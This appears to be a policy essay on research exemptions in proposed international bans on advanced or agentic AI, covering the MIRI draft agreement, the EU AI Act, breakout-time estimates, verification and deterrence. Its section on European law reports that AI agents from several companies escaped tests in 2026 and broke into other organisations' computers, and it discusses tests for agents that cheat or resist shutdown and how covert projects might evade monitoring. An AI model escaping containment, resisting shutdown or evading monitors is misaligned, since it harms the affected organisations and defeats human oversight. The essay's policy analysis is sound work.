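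The test depends mostly on the effects of the research. If a method made training ten times cheaper, a laboratory could not defend it by showing that it wanted the method for medicine. This avoids many arguments about motive, but the effects of research are hard to predict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, came partly from safety researchers and also made chatbots far more useful. Reviewers applying the draft might have called it safety work, a restricted advance in training, or both.

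To check that researchers follow the rules, American and Chinese officials could interview them, and auditors from the two countries could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, and think only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would still be allowed if it did not advance general AI abilities.

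### Presuming a forbidden purpose

Under the draft's definitions, members "shall" assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits and the technical body has not explicitly authorised it.

Suppose inspectors find that a hospital group has secretly done a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its managers say they were building a diagnostic tool. Under the clause, an accuser would need to prove only the size of the run and the lack of permission, without having to argue about what the managers intended. The hospital group and its government would have to explain the run's purpose. Because they could have asked for an exception, their failure to do so would count against them, much as failure to report a large stock of microbes would have under John Steinbruner's 1989 proposal.

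One good reason for such a rule is that nobody could prove a system met the draft's definition of superintelligence without building something that might destroy humanity. Governments might also act too late if they had to wait for proof of the developer's aim.

But the penalty for a mistaken presumption could be severe. Another article allows members to take "Protective Actions" against an actor when credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, members should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and an accused government has five days to answer a formal concern. Still, the presumption clause does not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption, and the council could review a strike only once it had begun. A developer that miscounted its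 FLOP would need a quick and reliable way to show that it had made a mistake.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a milder presumption than MIRI's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties, but the developer may argue that its model lacks those capabilities. MIRI's presumption is about what a model's maker wants, and it could help to justify an attack.

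The clause does not apply to authorised projects. If the technical body has approved a laboratory's run as a safety evaluation, nobody may presume that the laboratory has a forbidden aim, even if its staff are secretly using the results to prepare a more powerful system. The clause also does not cover prohibited research that stays below the training limits. In both cases, an accuser would have to prove purpose from plans, records and interviews, as with a biological laboratory. The presumption is therefore strong against undeclared training but does little about diversion, which is the abuse that a research exemption makes easiest.

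### The treaty published with the book

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, has the same training limits and the same presumption of a forbidden aim, but it gives the decisions to different people.

| Question | MIRI agreement | Treaty published with the book |
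|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The United States and China at first | Fifteen countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Who grants exceptions? | The technical body, subject to a veto by any council member | The agency, after a two-thirds vote of the council |
| Who approves monitored runs? | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing | An international agency; silence for 30 days counts as approval |
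| Who sees the details of a run? | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Which software research is restricted? | Work that would greatly improve general-purpose training or evade the limits | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and all AI research beyond machine learning |

If all fifteen members voted, ten could grant an exception over American or Chinese objections. That would be fairer to other countries, but if either power were outvoted, it seems very unlikely to let a rival conduct an exempt run. The MIRI version favors the two powers so that both will join.

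If the agency does not respond by the deadline, the project is approved. This favours researchers, because an overworked agency could not stop a project by ignoring it. However, the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, though member governments may appeal against excessive delays. Under the MIRI agreement, an inspector's failure to act counts as a refusal.

The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts more research than the MIRI agreement does. Its ban on exploring other approaches to AI could cover university projects that use very little computation. The treaty would also let countries make voluntary contributions to the agency for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on interpretability, which tries to explain how they work. The MIRI agreement's funding article has no such clause.

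### Proposals closer to a tool-only rule

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to a ban on agentic AI in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage tool AI instead. He proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model, as well as stricter licensing and liability for systems that combine the three traits. The essay has no separate exemption for research above the caps. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reads an earlier version of the essay as implying that some kinds of AI should never be built, in which case an agreement would never relax its limits.

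*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, contains a kind of research exemption. It calls for a ban of about twenty years on superintelligence, and for bans on AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment. It also proposes a joint international laboratory, called GUARD, which could work on more powerful systems than private developers could.

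Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a research program, so it has no legal exemption to examine. Bengio and his colleagues described it in a 2025 paper as a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. If it works, it could do some of the safety research that people now expect agents to do, so a tool-only rule could have a narrower exemption. But one proposed use is as a guardrail that judges whether an agent's next action is too dangerous, and its developers would need agents to test it on.

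None of these proposals has a detailed clause on who may keep an agent for study, how many copies they may run, or what they must do with it afterwards. A ban that allows only tool AI would need such a clause more urgently than a ban on superintelligence would, because companies already build and use agents in large numbers.

### The research exclusions in European law

The EU AI Act shows how a research exemption works in an enacted AI law. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), though the parliament's researchers have since updated that timeline. The Act regulates companies in the European market and does not ban advanced AI or agents.

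The Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, although *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes is also exempt, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it, and a defence ministry does not have to show that such work is defensive. The MIRI draft at least keeps military data centres under some monitoring.

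The exclusion for pre-release research became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when several companies' AI agents escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

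The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

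Lawyers who doubt the Commission's jurisdiction argue that the escapes happened during testing, which the Act excludes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He thinks its application to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

The Commission holds that makers of advanced models must manage risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. On this view, a company may do research freely but can break the law by failing to assess the risks of that research.

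It is unclear whether the exception for real-world testing applies when an agent escapes onto the internet. The agent is then in the real world, but the Act describes such testing as a planned exercise, with participants and official approval, to collect data on a system, whereas an escape is an accident. A company could argue that its test was still a laboratory test, and the Commission could reply that it stopped being one when the agent entered somebody else's computer. The Commission's position is more sensible, since an exclusion meant for the laboratory should not protect a company from the consequences outside it, though the company's reading of the text is still a serious one.

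On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

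A treaty could avoid this dispute by exempting only research done inside an isolated system, so that the exemption would end if the AI escaped. The Act's drafters drew the line at market release, which suits a product that does no harm until somebody buys it, but an agent can do harm as soon as it has a network connection and a task. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict models' internet access until developers have fixed safety problems.

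Reporting would remain a weakness. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A containment rule would help little if regulators learned of escapes only when a company or its victim chose to disclose them.

### National laboratories, a joint laboratory or no exemption

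If a treaty allows research on banned systems, each government could license its own laboratories to do it. The chemical treaty works roughly this way, with approved national facilities and international inspectors. Governments would probably accept this arrangement most readily, because they could keep their experts and would not have to rely on a rival's account of how dangerous a new system was. Independent teams would also be more likely to find one another's mistakes. But every licensed country would keep the chips, models and staff that a secret program would need, so other members would have to monitor all of these countries. The MIRI draft is a strict version of this arrangement that requires foreign approval before each large run. The EU's exclusions are looser because companies need no licence to use them.

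A joint laboratory would put the research in one place, under several governments. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The strongest advantage of a joint laboratory is that each government's scientists could see the work from inside, whereas inspectors at a national laboratory have to work out what their hosts are doing. No country would gain a private lead through exempt research, and a dangerous experiment would need to happen only once.

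However, the host country might seize the laboratory in a crisis, and thieves would need to break into only one site to steal its models. Staff would also take their knowledge home. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a discouraging precedent, would have put all dangerous atomic work under the control of an international authority. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. A country with a large lead in AI would be similarly tempted to delay sharing it.

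Scher and colleagues reject a joint development project as an alternative to a halt, arguing that an international body would not know how to align superintelligence either. But they include a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, so they object mainly to starting one too early. Their objection is good against a laboratory that would race to build superintelligence on everyone's behalf, but weaker against one that would study limited systems.

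The simplest rule would have no exemption. Monitors would need to show only that a prohibited run had taken place, just as under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty they need to show only that an explosion was nuclear. No government could use a safety institute as cover for a prohibited program, because safety institutes would be barred from having the system too.

The comparison with peaceful nuclear explosions favours the ban more than it should. Hardly anyone needed those explosions, so banning them did little harm. Many people use AI agents, and researchers have urgent questions about how agents fail. A complete ban on agents would also prevent governments from testing whether an agent they had seized could resist shutdown. The case for allowing no exemption is much stronger for training runs far larger than any yet attempted, since nobody depends on the systems they would produce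 and a failed experiment might be irreversible.

### The cost to alignment research

The MIRI draft would let much alignment research continue. Researchers could examine existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and, with approval, train them further using up to 10²³ FLOP. Experiments that need only small models would require no permission. Research on abilities and failures that appear only in stronger systems would be lost.

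Scher and colleagues expect that "far tougher alignment challenges" will probably appear only at advanced levels of ability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. They oppose building such systems for this reason, but it also means that decades of work on weaker models might miss the most important problems. One possible condition for lifting their restrictions is an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years. Someone would then have to judge whether success on permitted models was evidence about forbidden ones.

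Some AI companies hope to use AI to do alignment research, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may not be safe enough to trust with it. This is a reasonable argument against relying on the plan, but the research may still be useful, and a ban with no exemption would prevent anyone from finding out whether it is.

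The drafters focused on training because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence on their own. They warned that if models could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people run them, which would require more invasive monitoring. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the drafters' assumption is becoming outdated. If a ban exempted running powerful agents on safety problems, that work would now be harder to separate from using agents to build better AI.

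### Whether any such agreement is premature

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their draft. MIRI's *Summary* argues that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. It describes a gradual path in which the United States and China would first track chips at home and promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. They would later notify each other of major training runs, then test ways of verifying limits before signing a binding agreement.

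In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause to let safety research catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to Soares. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, prefers clearer rules and deterrent fines to a ban on research.

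Other critics think the danger is too uncertain to justify a ban. A 2023 survey asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put the chance below 10 percent, but 38 percent put it at 10 percent or more. A halt would also delay medical and economic benefits. The drafters answer that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, and that chips become harder to track as more of them spread around the world.

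Governments would also want to know how the agreement might end. Finke examined eight earlier treaties or pairs of treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that named conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. The organisation would need research to decide this, so his plan requires some kind of exemption.

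Uncertainty about the danger is a fair reason to hesitate over signing a ban, but a weaker reason to postpone work on its research clause. The Biological Weapons Convention's drafters left research undefined, and half a century later its members still have not agreed on a definition.

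## Whether exempt AI research would keep agentic capability within reach

Suppose governments banned agentic AI but licensed a few national laboratories to continue studying it. A government that later decided to break the ban would start with everything its laboratory had lawfully kept. Its breakout time could range from minutes to years, depending on what that was.

### What a licensed program would keep

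The times in this table are rough estimates for an experienced team.

| What the laboratory keeps | How soon it could yield a banned agent | What rivals could see |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | At once if the licence covers working agents, otherwise within hours or days | Almost nothing, unless monitors check what the chips are running |
| Chips | Days to years for a new training run, depending on their number | The building, its power supply and roughly how many chips it holds, but not their use |
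| Staff | Days to reassign them, against years to train newcomers | Changes of job, through interviews and employment records |
| Training methods | As soon as someone applies them with enough chips and data | Almost nothing |
| Test environments | As soon as someone uses them for training | Almost nothing |

A trained model is a file of numbers, and turning it into an agent takes no further training if it can already plan and use tools. A laboratory licensed only for tool AI might therefore be able to turn its model into an agent in a day, and people watching the building would see no difference.

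Chips are the easiest item to count. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. But inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing from the building or its electricity supply. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, so that a cluster can run existing models but cannot easily train large new ones. This is a sensible way to enforce a limit on training, but it would do little to enforce a ban on agents, because the cluster could still run existing models as agents.

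Skilled staff are scarcer than chips. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A licence would keep such people working together and maintain their skills. It might also keep them from taking more dangerous work. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work, so that they would not spread weapons skills. A licensed AI laboratory could serve the same purpose, but it would also add to its own government's latent capability.

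A training method is knowledge, sometimes a small piece of it, and no government can take it back once people have learned it. Test environments are more like equipment. They are simulated workplaces, such as a dummy company network, with tasks for an agent and software that scores the results. Safety researchers use them to find out whether an agent cheats or resists shutdown, but a developer can use the same tasks and scores to train an agent. An inspector would have trouble telling which purpose an environment served, as visitors to Soviet institutes did with aerosol chambers.

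### Why a laboratory model may already be the banned thing

Turning a dangerous microbe kept in a laboratory into a weapon requires producing it in quantity and finding a means of delivery. To do this, the Soviet program needed factories and filling lines, which outsiders could find.

An agent needs no factory, because anyone with access to the file can copy it, and it can work anywhere over a network connection. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 broke into other organisations' computers while they were still research subjects. A peaceful nuclear explosive was a bomb whatever its owner meant to do with it, so it is a closer parallel to a research agent than a culture of anthrax is.

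Scale still matters, because a government might want thousands of agents working at once, and every copy needs chips to run on. To that extent, data centres make it possible to run agents in large numbers, as fermenters made it possible to grow germs in large quantities. But a ban that allowed tool AI would leave the data centres open, and chips that run tool AI for customers can also run agents, so the facilities needed to run agents at scale would be legal and already built.

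Much also depends on how a treaty defines the banned thing. If it bans a use, a stored model becomes unlawful only when somebody connects it to tools. If it bans an ability, the model is unlawful as soon as its training ends, and only the licence protects the laboratory. An ability test would suit inspectors better, since they would not have to catch anyone in the act. However, nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, as Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out. (This is Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, writing alone.)

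### A breakout calculation

A government whose laboratory had no suitable model would need to train one, and how long that took would depend largely on its chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If a training run achieves half that speed, sixteen chips complete about 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, and ten thousand complete about 4.3 × 10²³.

The MIRI draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The 10,000-H100 cluster represents a licensed national laboratory. The last column of the table assumes that better methods keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, or 27-fold over three years.

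| Chips | Size of run with today's methods | Time today | Time for the same ability after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10²² FLOP | 15 days | 13 hours |
| 16 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | 54 days |
| 10,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 days | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 234 days | 9 days |

The draft starts monitoring at 10²² FLOP and prohibits new models above 10²⁴. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), frontier models in 2025 took 10 to 100 times that upper limit. The bottom row therefore represents the largest of them.

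A laboratory with ten thousand chips could pass the draft's upper limit in 2.3 days, less than half the five days an accused government has to answer a formal concern. Retraining an existing model up to the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would take less than six hours. Inspectors stationed in the building might stop either run, but a system of complaints and visits would be too slow. A treaty could allow more time to respond by limiting the chips at each exempt laboratory, since passing the upper limit with a thousand chips would take 23 days.

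Better methods would undo a limit on the number of unmonitored chips. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years sixteen unmonitored chips could do in 54 days what would take them four years today, and a job that now needs ten thousand chips would need about 370.

It would also become harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that investigators can detect most data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips or more, mainly from satellite images, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. This threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

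Exempt research on training methods threatens a ban more than exempt hardware does, because a better method helps every project that learns of it, including a secret one, while extra chips help only the laboratory that has them.

The estimate is weak in several places, and the errors do not all run in the same direction:

- Scher and colleagues reach times half as long for sixteen chips, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. On that basis the 54 days would be 27.
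- Half of the rated speed is a good result for a training run, and the calculation leaves out failed runs, data collection and debugging. A real project would take longer.
- The threefold rate comes from 2024 research on language models. A ban on research might slow it, while AI systems that do research themselves might speed it up. Progress is also uneven. The same 2024 research credited one invention, the transformer, with a 7.2-fold saving.
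- Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so sixteen chips might not get the full factor of 27.

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous agent requires. The draft's limits are cautious guesses, and crossing one would not in itself produce a dangerous system. A government that had kept a capable agent under its research licence could skip training altogether, so all the times in the table are too long for this case, which matters most.

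### How little computing new methods need

Limits on chips might also slow research on methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, tested this by listing 36 advances that went into two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each advance, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total computation its experiments used and the speed of the hardware.

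About half of the advances would still have been possible if no researcher had owned more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible if total computation had been capped at the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, around 10²¹ FLOP. The MIRI draft starts monitoring at ten times that level.

The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, is the most striking example. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its experiments and trained every model on one machine with eight chips. Under the assumptions above, sixteen H100s could repeat them all in about an hour and a half.

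A quarter of the advances needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for testing, such as a method of spreading a training run across a cluster, which used hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

Barnett concludes that limits on computing are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically. This may not hold for future work, because the computation used in advances that needed a significant amount of it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued until 2028, the typical advance would take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about a thousand H100s, so a strict cap would block many more advances.

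The study also counts only published experiments, so the research, including all its failures, took more resources than the study shows. It leaves out closed companies' methods and everything developers do after a model's initial training, when they do much of the work of teaching it to act as an agent. But researchers working under a cap would waste less, and might have managed more than half of the list.

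A method that works in small experiments may not work at full size. Scher cites practitioners who report that many promising ideas fail on larger models. A secret project would eventually have to run a larger test or risk using an unproven method. A licensed laboratory would have less difficulty, because it could run the small experiments freely and request permission for the large one as safety research.

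### Checking a ban on research

If hardware limits cannot stop this research, a treaty would have to prohibit it and verify compliance. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms: eight for covert projects, twelve for declared organisations that do risky work, five for monitoring known chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are prevention or education rather than verification in the usual sense.

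The options for monitoring a licensed laboratory look fairly good, because it would be a declared organisation. It could register its research plans in advance, as hospitals do for clinical trials. Software could check its code for forbidden methods and show inspectors only the suspicious parts, which would keep the rest confidential. Permanent auditors could work on site, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

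Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A government could use one both to test ideas and to run AI systems that come up with them. A secret project needs rare specialists as well as chips while people do most of the research, but it will need only chips once AI systems can do that work. AI companies are working to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect.

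Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to detect covert projects. This fits the Soviet case, in which defectors supplied information that satellites could not. Scher proposes paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to informants' families.

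Whistleblowers are less useful against diversion. Most of the Soviet scientists on Problem 5 had nothing to report, because they did not know where their results went. Researchers at a licensed AI laboratory could be in the same position if their government passed their findings to a secret team.

One of Scher's proposals would have inspectors review training runs on the large monitored clusters for undeclared methods. A secret team could still discover a new method, but could not use it on those clusters without exposing it to inspectors. The review would not help if the team had enough hidden chips of its own.

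Making the research a crime would also deter most people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. An exemption would probably weaken this deterrent, because people could still make a respectable career of some of the research.

Advocates of a pause disagree about how much AI research should be secret. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together while publishing much of what they learn. In an online discussion of the scenario, one critic argued that researchers who can share ideas freely will eventually find a method so efficient that limits on data centres no longer matter. The critic wanted only cleared researchers to have advanced knowledge, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories.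 One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Another participant saw a problem with mutual oversight. If officials from both countries watched researchers discover an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it, and each could use it in secret. A joint international laboratory would have the same problem, because its staff would take the method home with them.

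### How far the historical comparison holds

The Soviet case resembles the AI case in important ways. A chip that runs a medical model can also run an agent, just as a fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Suspicion would also be strong from the start. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, much as Soviet leaders assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Early work also leaves little trace, since a few people with eight chips can make important advances.

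Large stocks of AI chips are much better documented than Soviet fermenters were. The Soviet Union could buy standard fermenters abroad from suppliers who had no reason to be suspicious, but advanced AI chips come from very few sources. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced, enough for a hundred clusters of ten thousand.

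The small number of AI experts helps less in detecting a secret program than it seems to. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research. Biopreparat alone employed about 30,000, and its purpose stayed hidden from most of the world for years, so a program can employ that many people without revealing its purpose. Many AI researchers, however, have published papers or worked for well-known companies, so governments could list them before a ban began and notice when several changed jobs. The list would become much less useful as AI systems took over the research.

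An AI treaty could also include inspections from the beginning. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. This could rule out hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors can also rerun a declared computing job and compare the results, whereas nobody could repeat a Soviet aerosol test from 1985 to learn what it had been for.

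It is less certain whether governments would agree to strong inspections. Under the MIRI draft, a host country must admit a challenge inspection team within 24 hours, but every member of the executive council must first consent, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run independent intelligence efforts and see all the data that the technical body collects. Still, the arrangement resembles the Security Council veto that weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote.

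On balance, the comparison is weak for a large hidden data centre but strong for what a licensed laboratory would keep in its files, such as models and training methods. Inspectors of an AI ban could know far more about equipment than the teams that visited Biopreparat did, but they would not be much better able to find out what had happened to a copied model or a new training method.

### Whether latent capability deters cheating

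Some theorists think a ban is more stable if everyone could quickly resume the banned activity. In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell proposed that countries give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks. A government that cheated would gain little, because its rivals would soon be armed again. The economist Thomas Schelling objected in 2009 that this arrangement would leave countries ready to rearm at short notice, each afraid that another would start first.

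Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to AI with a mathematical model. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their systems but continue safety research. Either may secretly resume. If the other finds out in time, it can restart its own program. In Gan's main example, each outcome has a value to each country:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
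|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. A country considering cheating can get a certain 2.5 by complying, or it can cheat and get 3.2 if it isn't discovered in time and 1.0 if it is. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, so monitoring can deter it without being nearly perfect.

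The result depends on the victim's ability to restart. If it had scrapped its chips and dismissed its researchers, discovering the cheating would not help it, and the cheat would have nothing to fear. This is a serious argument for letting both sides keep licensed laboratories. India went 24 years between nuclear tests, which at least shows that a country can keep such an ability for a long time without using it, though India was under no treaty obligation.

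In the same model, however, latent capability also weakens the agreement over time. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the time a cheating follower would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. As that time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. Closely matched rivals have less time, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

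Growth in computing power drives this decline, so limiting that growth should slow or stop it. The MIRI draft would let its executive council cap annual chip production to prevent a rapid breakout. The draft also considers eliminating AI chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It concludes that the extra time is not clearly worth the loss of useful AI, because it judges that governments can track the chips.

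Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and says that some of the values behind them are not guided by evidence. The standard of deterrence is also low for a technology that might do irreversible harm, because at the 32 percent threshold a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. The model also rests on the assumption that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. In the example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would pull ahead, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts. A breakout would then be worth the risk only if a temporary lead was valuable in itself.

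Another argument for keeping a large lawful stock of chips is that a secret project would be small by comparison. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the AI Futures Project's proposal, says that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. The project's members are less sure in *Additional research for Plan A*, where they report differing intuitions about covert projects and "substantial uncertainty".

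To keep the chips without the breakout risk, they also propose that each side hold switches that disable the other's new data centres, or that both build in third countries, where a rival could destroy the chips without starting a war. If the agreement failed, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it. One weakness is that this would favour whichever side had hidden chips that the switches did not reach.

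A country that wanted to leave the MIRI agreement openly would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters in the meantime. That is ample warning if the country complies. After leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, despite the sanctions it could expect. A government willing to ignore the withdrawal rules could use ten thousand chips for a prohibited run within the first week.

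Deterrence by restart works best when a breakout takes months, as it might if exempt laboratories kept only chips and staff and had to train a new system. It works badly if a laboratory already has an agent. In Gan's example, the agreement holds only while a country has at least 6.9 months to discover cheating and respond. If it had one week, the monitoring required under the same formula would be about thirty times what the two countries would be willing to pay for.
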